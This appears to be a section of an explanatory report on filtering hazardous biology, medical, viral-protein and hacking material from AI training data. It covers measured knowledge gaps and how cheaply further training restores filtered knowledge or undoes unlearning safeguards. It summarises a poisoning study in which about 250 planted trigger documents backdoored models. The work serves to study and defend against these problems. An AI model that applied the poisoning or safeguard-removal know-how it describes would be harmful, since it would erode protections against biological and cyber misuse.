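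A training cutoff causes different errors from a topic filter. A model that never read about a disease predicts text about it poorly. But if a country changes its prime minister after the cutoff, the training data contain thousands of pages that name the old one and none that name the new one, so the model learns the old name well and is likely to give it confidently. The weights also don't contain the current date, so the model depends on its prompt for it and may produce text questioning the date it is given, as Gemini models did with the year 2026.

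### How a filter for sexual images removed women

A filter can also change the proportion of content that its makers never meant to affect. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (June 2022) describes a case that the company found and measured in DALL·E 2, a model that generates images from written descriptions. To keep the model from producing violent or sexual pictures, OpenAI trained classifiers to find such images among hundreds of millions of captioned ones. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms, because it reasoned that it could teach a model more later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break any rule.

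To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. It suggested that the original dataset may have shown women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers themselves may have been biased. The ratio of "woman" to "man" therefore fell by about 9%, which looks small beside the change in the pictures of chief executives, so the model seems to have amplified the shift in its data. However, OpenAI gave no counts for the pictures, and the average over all captions could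 hide a larger loss among images of women at work.

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, which makes some of the remaining images count for more in training. In its example, a dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog photographs. If a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining photographs are of cats. Doubling the loss on every dog photograph restores the balance, as if each appeared twice.

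For the real dataset, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, with equal numbers of each. It gave image x the weight

weight(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, because images like it are four times as common there as in the filtered data. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier weak. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give every remaining image the same weight, since the filter keeps them all, and would correct nothing. A weaker classifier detects only that a broad kind of image has become rarer.

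After reweighting, both words were within 1% of their original frequencies. OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and its pictures came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias. Reweighting cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed entirely, because no examples remain to be given more weight. For the next version, OpenAI also made the filters less strict. According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this increased the amount of training data and reduced the bias against women.

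### Why these gaps are harder to reason about

OpenAI could diagnose the problem because it had both the unfiltered and the filtered data, and a model trained on each. For most unplanned omissions, nobody has two such datasets or models to compare.

Nobody can list every missing page, because the web changes constantly and, as *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) notes, it can't be fully enumerated at any moment. Lists of pages that were crawled and then rejected are possible but uncommon, because developers usually publish only the pages they kept. Ostendorff therefore had to extract and score three million pages afresh. Dodge and colleagues could measure the effect of C4's blocklist only by comparing C4 with a version made without the blocklist.

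Comparison models are rare too, but for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) trained two models with 1.5 billion weights each. One was trained on FineWeb-Edu, and the other on the same corpus without any site that refused AI crawlers in January 2025. Leaving out those sites removed 8% of the tokens. Across ten general tests, the model trained without them averaged 42.8% and the other 42.5%. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well made almost no difference.

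Republished text may be part of the reason. In the full corpus, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 words with a *New York Times* page. Excluding sites that disallowed crawlers, including the newspaper's own, lowered this only to 0.267%, because other sites had copied or quoted the articles.

The general tests missed a gap in medicine. Fan and colleagues further trained a model that had already seen 1.6 trillion tokens without the refusing sites, using another 100 billion tokens with or without the refusing medical sites. Including those sites raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. The evidence is modest, since a model with much less prior training showed no gain on the first test. The team found the gap because the list of refusing sites had led them to test medicine. Accidental omissions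 often provide no such clue about what to test, unlike deliberate filters, which have a known target.

The amount of data removed is a poor predictor of how much a model changes. OpenAI removed near-duplicate images, almost a quarter of its dataset, and human judges slightly preferred the resulting model. Its safety filters for sex and violence removed only 5% but changed who appeared in the pictures the model generated.

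Omissions can also compound or overlap. If each of three independent filters keeps 80% of one group's text and 60% of another's, about 51% of the first group's text remains and 22% of the second's. When omissions overlap, the same page is missing for several reasons. A regional newspaper, for example, may block AI crawlers, receive few visits from Common Crawl and score poorly on a quality filter. Training a comparison model without the quality filter would not restore the newspaper's articles, so the filter would appear to have caused no loss there.

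## How much a filtered model fails to learn

A deliberate filter has a known target, so researchers know what to test for. Four groups have trained filtered models from scratch and published the size of the gap between them and unfiltered models. One group reports a fall of about three percentage points on a multiple-choice test, and another reports a 7,000-fold loss of efficiency. The filters differed in strength, but much of the difference between these results comes from how each group measured what its models had failed to learn.

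### Allowing for guesses

Chen and colleagues built their filtered dataset from a larger pool so that the filtered and unfiltered models had the same number of training documents. The unfiltered model correctly answered 33.7% of the hazardous questions from WMDP, and the filtered model correctly answered 30.8%.

Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing. Only the accuracy above that level reflects knowledge, so the team subtracted 25 from both results:

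share of performance kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering cut the model's lead over guessing by 33%. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, which is large relative to the 2.9-point difference between the filtered and unfiltered models. At the extremes of those margins, the cut would be 25% or 41%.

Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge for filtering to remove. If each model answered correctly whenever it knew the answer and guessed otherwise, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. At the threshold the team chose, filtering caused no significant drop in natural science, general knowledge, prose or code. Mathematics results were noisier, with gains at some thresholds and losses at others.

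### Questions that give the answer away

O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered model until it answered half of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, so there was more knowledge for their filters to keep out. But they found that the test overstates what a model knows, because always picking the longest option would score 46%.

The team therefore made two stricter versions. The first dropped the questions that three other language models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868 questions. In the second, the model was not shown the list of options. The researchers instead measured the probability the model assigned to each answer on its own, adjusted for length, and counted a question as correct if the right answer scored highest. This method could be used for 1,076 questions.

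The filtered models scored at about chance when they were not shown the answer options. They still did worse than the unfiltered model when they were shown the options, but better than models the team had treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of hazardous text. The team suspects that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which filtering biology text does not prevent.

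A failed experiment supports this suspicion. The team rewrote the hazardous papers to make them false and added them to the midtraining data, expecting the filtered models' scores to fall further, but the scores often rose. False papers should not teach correct answers, so the models had probably learned enough of the vocabulary to pick out a likely option. So although the multiple-choice result suggests that some knowledge remains, the near-chance result without options is stronger evidence that it is missing.

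### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. Even in medicine, only their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, were good enough for exam questions to show the effect of filtering. After some training in answering questions, the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall, except for a slight drop in biology after token filtering.

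The researchers also had the models answer common health questions, and a Claude model graded the answers. Token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of 10 to 20, and relevance and coherence by a factor of 3 or 4. Document filtering did less damage.

When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model named contaminated food and the bacterium responsible. The model trained with document filtering also mentioned food, but gave other bacteria, such as Salmonella, as the cause. One of the token-filtered models wrote a fluent paragraph that listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes and showed no knowledge of what botulism is.

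### Compute slowdown

Exam scores don't help much in comparing models of different sizes, because small models score near chance with or without a filter. Rathi and Radford therefore also expressed the gap as a compute slowdown, calculated from the loss on medical text.

They first trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted each one's medical loss against the amount of computation used to train it. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points lie roughly on a line. They then took a filtered model's medical loss and used the line to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown compares the two amounts:

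slowdown = computation used for the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

With token filtering, the model with 1.8 billion weights predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford trained larger models on proportionally more text, so computation rose roughly with the square of the number of weights. A 7,000-fold difference in computation therefore corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in model size, and a 30-fold difference to about a 5.5-fold one. On medical text, the token-filtered model was comparable to an unfiltered model with about 22 million weights, and the document-filtered model to one with about 330 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extrapolating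 the trend to smaller models.

A large slowdown can correspond to a moderate difference in loss, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. Suppose ten times the computation lowers the loss by 11%. A 7,000-fold slowdown then means a loss 56% higher than the unfiltered model's, and a 30-fold slowdown means a loss 19% higher.

The measure is also biased towards token filtering. The 7,000 figure comes from the version that replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model was never trained to predict the words that make up the test. Rathi and Radford added the exams and written answers partly for this reason. Further training on medical papers is also much more efficient than training on general web text, so the figure doesn't mean that restoring the model's medical knowledge would take 7,000 times the computation.

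### Removing viral proteins

Developers also filter protein data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a protein language model learns to fill in letters hidden during training. Such models help biologists design proteins, but they could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when these models train without viral proteins.

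The team trained models with the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, or 4.8% of the entries in the database. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. For the models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much.

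In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. The team compared each model's ranking of mutations with laboratory measurements, using a correlation that is 1 when the rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Filtering out the viral proteins lowered the average correlation for viral proteins by 0.124 at 3 billion weights and by 0.068 at 650 million. The team found no significant effect in smaller models. In another test, the models predicted which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. Filtering lowered precision on viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points at the largest size and slightly improved it on other proteins.

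An average drop is a poor guide to how a filter affects predictions for a particular pathogen, because losses vary widely between viral families. Most of the loss in mutation prediction came from the retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation fell by 0.342, compared with only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. The unfiltered model had predicted retroviral proteins better than those of any other viral family, so there was more performance to lose.

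### Why the gap grows with model size

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same on all three of their tests. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* reports the same trend in language models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger filtered models do learn more from whatever the filter missed, but unfiltered models improve even faster with size because they have much more material on the subject to learn from.

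The table shows how much mutation prediction improved from the smallest to the largest protein model when the filter removed all viral proteins but kept their non-viral relatives.

| Gain in correlation from 8 million to 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered models | +0.196 | +0.232 |
| Filtered models | +0.071 | +0.231 |
| Share of the gain that filtered models kept | 36% | 99% |

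The filtered models improved on viral proteins as they grew, but they fell further behind the unfiltered models. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the share of the viral gain they kept runs from 13% to 60%. The team also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the pattern.

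The same thing can be written as a pair of equations. If C is the amount of computation, the loss on the target domain roughly follows

unfiltered loss = A · C^(−α)

filtered loss = B · C^(−β)

where A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponents set how quickly each loss falls, and Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α. Finding the computation at which an unfiltered model would match the filtered model's loss gives

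slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^((α − β)/α)

The exponent of C is positive, so the slowdown grows as developers use more computation. If β were half of α, the slowdown would grow with the square root of C, so a hundredfold increase in computation would make it ten times larger.

This holds only while both curves keep their shape. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that the filter misses. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, more than 1,500 times as many as the largest model they trained.

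Longer training may also widen the gap. Maiwald and colleagues trained for 150,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original ESM-2, and the effect on viral proteins was still growing in the 650-million-parameter model when they stopped.

### Text that the filter leaves behind

Rathi and Radford's data help explain why document filtering produced a 30-fold slowdown and token filtering a 7,000-fold one. Only about 23% of their training documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document filter removed only 18% of the documents, so at least 19% of all documents stayed in the training data even though more than a tenth of their tokens were medical. About half the tokens the filter removed were not medical.

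Token filtering reached these scattered passages, but imperfectly. The classifier disagreed with the researchers' reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and some of those labels were wrong. Models trained with this filter still scored near chance on the medical exams.

Filtering also works less well when it starts late. In models of up to 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford found that waiting until 40% of the way through training to switch on the token filter made it about ten times less effective. A developer who filters only the later stages of training, which are smaller and cheaper to check, would therefore get much less benefit from the same classifier.

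### Transfer from related subjects

Even a perfect filter would leave related subjects in the training data, and a model can apply some of what it learns from them to the target domain. In the larger protein models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of its fitness (how well the mutated protein or virus functions). This is probably because the same physical forces hold viral and non-viral proteins together, so a model can learn about stability from either.

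Maiwald and colleagues also trained their largest filtered model further on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter was not meant to exclude. The model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. The extra training taught both models something general about mutations, but it did not replace what the filtered model had missed about viruses.

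Transfer was weaker between families of viruses. When the team removed only some families, the model got worse mostly on those families. It had seen many other viral proteins, but it could not use them to make up for the missing ones.

The medical models show less evidence of transfer. Rathi and Radford kept biology in the training data, but the filtered models still scored little above chance on the two medical exams. A larger model might work out more medicine from the same biology.

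### Facts inferred from scattered hints

A model may also learn a fact that no document states. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between well-known cities and an unnamed city that appeared only as a code number. Identifying the city requires combining several distances. The fine-tuned model could name the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without having the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning.

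The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, meaning that the model infers a conclusion from evidence spread across its training data. In other experiments, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and one trained only on a function's inputs and outputs could write its definition. But the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

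This is a problem for filters that classify each document separately. Suppose a developer removes every page that names the ingredient responsible for a dangerous reaction. Hundreds of harmless pages may remain that each rule out one alternative, and nothing in any single page would lead a classifier to flag it. Rathi and Radford cite this research when they discuss the weakness of masking the loss.

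A later study gives some reason to doubt that models can rebuild a whole subject this way. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examined the internal activations of fine-tuned models that made this kind of inference. In many cases, fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector to the activations, which shifted them toward a general concept. If the Paris experiment works this way, it depends on the model already having a concept of Paris, learned from millions of ordinary pages. A model trained without an entire field has fewer such concepts to connect the hints to. Inference is therefore a more serious risk when a developer removes a few facts from a subject that the model otherwise knows well.

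### How few leftover documents matter

Filters always miss some documents, so it matters whether the effect of those documents depends on their number or on their share of the data. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour, suggests that the number can matter more. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on data that included planted documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text. About 250 of these documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

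If learning a dangerous subject worked the same way, filtering would be nearly hopeless. A filter that catches 95% of 400,000 hazardous documents leaves 20,000, which is 80 times as many as the poisoning attack needed. The problem would also get worse as training sets grew, because a filter that misses a fixed share of hazardous documents misses more of them in a larger corpus.

The comparison is weak, though, because the planted documents all teach one simple behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The phrase occurs nowhere else, so no other text dilutes the association, and producing gibberish takes no knowledge. Virology involves thousands of different facts, and many may appear only once or not at all in the leftover documents. Nobody wrote those documents to change the model, either. The near-chance scores in medicine and biology confirm that models with a few billion weights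 need far more than a few hundred stray documents to learn a subject.

Poisoning studies are a better guide to what a model learns when many pages repeat a single fact. If a filter misses 250 copies of the same short set of instructions, perhaps because it handles their language or format badly, those copies resemble the studies' planted documents much more closely than 250 unrelated pages would. The filter's recall is the same in both cases, although the repeated text is easier to learn.

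Missing even a small share of the documents a filter should remove can weaken its effect, as in Shilov and colleagues' test with Spanish stories. Nobody has yet measured how many missed documents are enough to teach a dangerous subject to a model as large as those now in use.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of removing a skill

Moonshot cut material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an October 2026 model far larger than those in the four studies. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting, the cuts covered both the training text and the reinforcement learning exercises. Moonshot wanted to make the model worse at finding and exploiting software flaws without harming its general programming ability.

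Moonshot tested the effect of the filtering by having models exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin reports that a version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept about 83% of the unfiltered version's improvement over Kimi K3. It scored below a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which solved 85.7% according to Moonshot.

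Failures doubled from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks, which looks like a larger change than the fall in successes from 90.5% to 81%. The unfiltered model was already close to the maximum score, so the filter may have reduced ability on harder tasks by more than the test could show. Even so, the filtered model exploited about four flaws out of five, so it was not ignorant of hacking.

One reason is that Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 rather than from scratch. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, concludes that the two models share a base and differ mainly in post-training. Filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned. In the four research studies, by contrast, the filtered models had never trained on the removed text. The Kimi result is therefore weak evidence about what filtering from the beginning would achieve.

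The other reason would apply even to a model trained from scratch. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, write its own program and fix it when it fails. Ordinary programming text and practice on ordinary programming tasks both teach these skills. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as a major advance in coding, which is likely to make it somewhat better at hacking too. A filter broad enough to prevent that would also remove much of what makes the model useful.

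A model can't use general ability to work out a rare fact, such as which mutations appeared in a particular laboratory strain of a virus. It has to learn the fact from text that states it, and only a few specialised papers may do so. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best on this kind of precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data.

Most dangerous tasks need both facts and skills, so the benefit of a filter depends on which is harder to get without the removed text. For a biological weapon, a missing fact may stop even a model that reasons well. In hacking, a filter could remove published descriptions of known flaws, but a model that can find new flaws by reading code needs them less.

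## How much further training restores what was filtered out

Filtering protects an open-weight model only if retraining it on the missing subject is expensive. Researchers measure this protection, called tamper resistance, by training a filtered model further on that subject and testing it at intervals until it does as well as an unfiltered model of the same design.

### The recovery test

The cost of recovery is the smallest number of tokens, n, for which

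loss of the filtered model after n tokens of further training ≤ loss of the unfiltered model

with both losses measured on the target domain. Some researchers compare scores on test questions instead of losses.

The cost of further training can be estimated from the number of tokens. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 3 billion weights on 1 billion tokens takes about 18 billion billion operations, or 18 exaFLOPs. Maiwald and colleagues assume that an H100, a widely used AI processor, costs $4 an hour to rent and runs at 34% of its top speed. On those assumptions, the training takes about 15 hours on one H100 and costs $60.

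This price covers only the computing, not the work of finding suitable text or the skill needed to run the training. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, but text on other subjects may be much harder to get.

### Safeguards that leave the knowledge in place

Tamper resistance is easiest to judge by comparison, usually with safeguards that developers add after pretraining. The most common of these is refusal training, in which the model learns from examples of an assistant declining harmful requests. O'Brien points out in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that this changes how the model answers but leaves the unsafe knowledge in the weights. In their own summary of Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues argue that suppressing knowledge this way could work only when users access the model through a service the developer monitors.

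Unlearning methods try to change what the model knows. One of the most widely tested is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which later layers use to make the prediction. RMU trains a finished model to minimise

‖h(target text) − r‖² + α ‖h(other text) − h₀(other text)‖²

Here h is the representation in the model being changed, h₀ is the representation in the original model, r is a fixed list of random numbers, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pushes the representation of target text towards noise, and the second keeps the representation of all other text as it was.

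Circuit breaking, the method that O'Brien and colleagues compared with filtering, works on a similar principle. It adds small sets of extra weights at several layers and trains them to turn the representation of harmful text in a direction unrelated to its original one, while keeping the representation of harmless text the same.

Both methods can make a model fail questions on the target domain without erasing any facts. The training succeeds once the representations are scrambled, which may take only a small change to the weights. The weights that encode the subject can stay largely unchanged, and a little further training can undo the scrambling.

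A model's loss before retraining is a poor guide to how long its lack of knowledge will last. When Rathi and Radford retrained their medical models, the RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost at once, while theirs fell gradually. At 1.8 billion weights, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model to match the unfiltered one. Masking the loss on medical tokens raised this to 3 times, and replacing the tokens with a placeholder raised it to 13 times.

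### Ten thousand steps of retraining

Deep Ignorance reports the longest published test on a language model. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on the hazardous biology papers they had used to build their filter. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and ran the test four times. Earlier safeguards for open-weight models had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

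The filtered models resisted for the whole test, which the team describes as a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after pretraining. They were also the most resistant models in all but one of the other attacks. The exception was an attack that disturbed the model's internal activity while it answered multiple-choice questions. The same attack failed when the model could not see the answer options, so it may have brought out general test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology.

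The team then repeated the retraining with ordinary Wikipedia articles in place of the biology papers. The filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but the models with circuit breaking quickly recovered the scores they had lost. General articles could hardly have taught the answers, so those models must have kept the knowledge. A company that adapts a model with circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident.

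Filtering has a different weakness, which is that filtered models can still use information in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions the team wrote from the abstracts of biology papers when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood retraining followed by a prompt that contained the answer.

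### What recovery costs in money

Maiwald and colleagues estimated what the Deep Ignorance test would cost an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two H200 processors. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs, so they estimate that a single run that updates every weight takes close to 10 processor-hours and costs about $50. If each run took 17 hours, it would cost about $170.

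Both amounts are tiny compared with the original model's training. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the 550 billion that O'Brien and colleagues used to train it. Filtering was more than ten times as durable as the alternatives, but the alternatives took almost no further training to undo.

It is less clear whether $50 of further training is enough for a full recovery. O'Brien and colleagues say their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of it, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as the most that recovery takes.

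Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery in their protein models by retraining them on the viral proteins the filter had removed. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, took between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins. That is 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. The range is wide because the team tested this model at only four points during retraining. The model recovered its ability to predict the effects of mutations sooner, after 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs.

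Retraining slightly worsened the models' predictions for non-viral proteins. In the models with 650 million weights, the loss on these proteins rose by 0.011 to 0.026, while retraining closed a gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins.

The recovery seems to have been more than superficial. The team gave the recovered model and the unfiltered model the same additional training on laboratory measurements of mutations. On viral proteins absent from that training, the two models' correlations with the measurements differed by no more than 0.001. The correlation for the filtered model that had not been retrained was 0.063 lower.

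### Retraining a genome model

Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts DNA sequences. For safety, its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. It is a useful case because scientists use the model and outside researchers have tested the effect of the filtering.

Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, retrained the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Since DNA has four letters, a model that guesses blindly has a perplexity of 4. On 12 viruses kept out of the retraining, retraining lowered Evo 2's perplexity from 3.83, barely better than guessing, to 3.55. A control model retrained on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference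 between the two retrained models was not statistically significant.

The team also tested whether the models could pick out mutations that help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies. None of the models had trained on that virus. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the retrained model scored 0.59, the original Evo 2 did no better than chance, and a specialised tool scored 0.8.

The retraining clearly taught Evo 2 something about human viruses, but how much of the lost ability came back is hard to say without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues note that nobody has one.

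Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found faster recovery on some tests. After further training that took 28.9 hours of H100 time, or about $116 at $4 an hour, the average correlation between Evo 2's predictions and measured mutation effects rose from 0.034 to 0.164. That was close to the score of an unfiltered protein model, which the team used for comparison because no unfiltered Evo 2 was available.

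Retraining on some viruses improved the model's predictions more for close relatives than for distant ones. When Wei and colleagues left one species out of the retraining but included others from its genus, the model predicted the missing species about as well as familiar harmless DNA after less than an hour of H100 time. When they left out a whole genus, much longer retraining on the rest of its family helped only a little in one case and made no significant difference in another.

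Retraining also takes less expertise than it used to. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black report in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to repeat the work of Black and colleagues in a weekend for about $760.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

A filter only withholds text about the target domain, so it gives the model no signal about that domain. In DETER, Glarou and Jaggi tested whether a developer could also use some of the removed text to train the model against the domain.

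Their models learned from filtered web pages in the normal way. After every 50 ordinary steps, the training program took one step on a batch of the removed medical documents, with the sign reversed:

w′ = w + c η ∇L(w; m)

Here m is the batch of medical text and c sets the strength of the suppression. Adding the gradient, a method called gradient ascent, raises the loss, so the model gets worse at predicting medical text.

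Gradient ascent on a finished model tends to damage its general abilities. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that it does less harm during pretraining because the ordinary training steps between the ascent steps keep reinforcing useful predictions on other subjects. They also tried six more elaborate ways of suppressing the subject, and none gave a better balance between tamper resistance and general ability.

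The table shows how much further training on medical papers, in millions of tokens, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
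| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took about 20 times as much further training with suppression as with filtering alone. Adding RMU to a filtered model multiplied the training needed by only about 1.5.

The side effects were mostly in biology, the subject closest to medicine. In the smallest model, suppression raised the loss on correct answers to biology questions by 1.01, about twice as much as filtering alone. In the largest, it raised the loss by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone and more than 1 for token filtering or RMU. The largest suppressed model also did slightly worse than the filtered one on general questions.

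Much of this depends on whether ordinary training steps and suppression steps share the same running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi kept a separate set for each. When they used a single set in their smallest model, the loss on medical text rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, apparently a far stronger safeguard, but nearly all of that rise disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. Using a single set also raised the loss on biology text by 25.6.

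A classifier's mistakes also do more damage under suppression than under ordinary filtering. If the classifier wrongly labels a harmless document as medical, filtering only removes the document from the training data, but suppression may train the model to predict it badly.

Even with suppression, recovery took very little training. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. Training on them would take less than a minute on one H100 and cost about four cents, at the speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that every model they tested caught up with the unfiltered one, and that they tested only medicine and models of up to about a billion weights.

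### Why the figures differ so much

One filtered model recovered after 0.10 million tokens of further training, while a model in another study had not recovered after 305 million. The table lists these figures with two others. The first two rows cover biology, the third medicine, and the last viral proteins. The token figure for the protein model is estimated from the amount of computation.

| Study | Weights in the filtered model | Measure of recovery | Tokens of further training | Share of pretraining tokens |
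|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Questions on hazardous biology | Resisted up to 305 million | 0.06% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 to 92 million | 2.3% to 2.5% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | About 0.25% to 0.4% |

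Much of the difference probably comes from the unfiltered model each team compared against. Glarou and Jaggi trained theirs on educational web pages, then retrained and tested the filtered models on medical research papers. The unfiltered model had not specialised in such papers, so its loss on them was easy to match. A filtered model could close much of the gap in loss by learning the papers' style and vocabulary.

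Shilov and colleagues set a much harder standard for recovery. Their unfiltered model had trained on about 137 million tokens of Wikipedia biology articles, and they retrained and tested the filtered models on the same kind of article. To match the unfiltered model, a filtered model had to train on more than 60% as many biology tokens.

Whether a model appears to have recovered also depends on whether recovery is measured by loss or by test questions. Glarou and Jaggi kept retraining their two largest models long after they had matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers. At the end, the models trained with suppression were still worse at medical questions than those trained with filtering alone, so models that have recovered by loss can still differ in medical knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested for particular facts, which may appear only a few times in 305 million tokens.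 The protein models, however, regained their ability to predict mutations before their loss had fully recovered.

A broader filter does not always make recovery much slower. Shilov and colleagues' strict filter removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well as biology, but it raised the number of tokens needed for recovery only from 85 million to 92 million. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus, and their filtered models recovered fastest of all. Breadth matters more when the person retraining the model cannot get text on the exact subject that is missing. The Evo 2 results suggest that data on close relatives can then fill a narrow gap, but not a wide one.

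Because of these differences, comparisons within a study are more reliable than comparisons between studies. Shilov and colleagues' RMU model recovered after 13 million tokens, about a seventh of what their filtered models needed. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues and by Rathi and Radford, filtering also outlasted methods applied to a finished model, although its advantage ranged from 1.5 times to more than ten times.

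### Whether larger models are harder to restore

Filtering leaves a wider gap in larger models, but larger models also learn more from each token. Researchers disagree about which effect is stronger during retraining.

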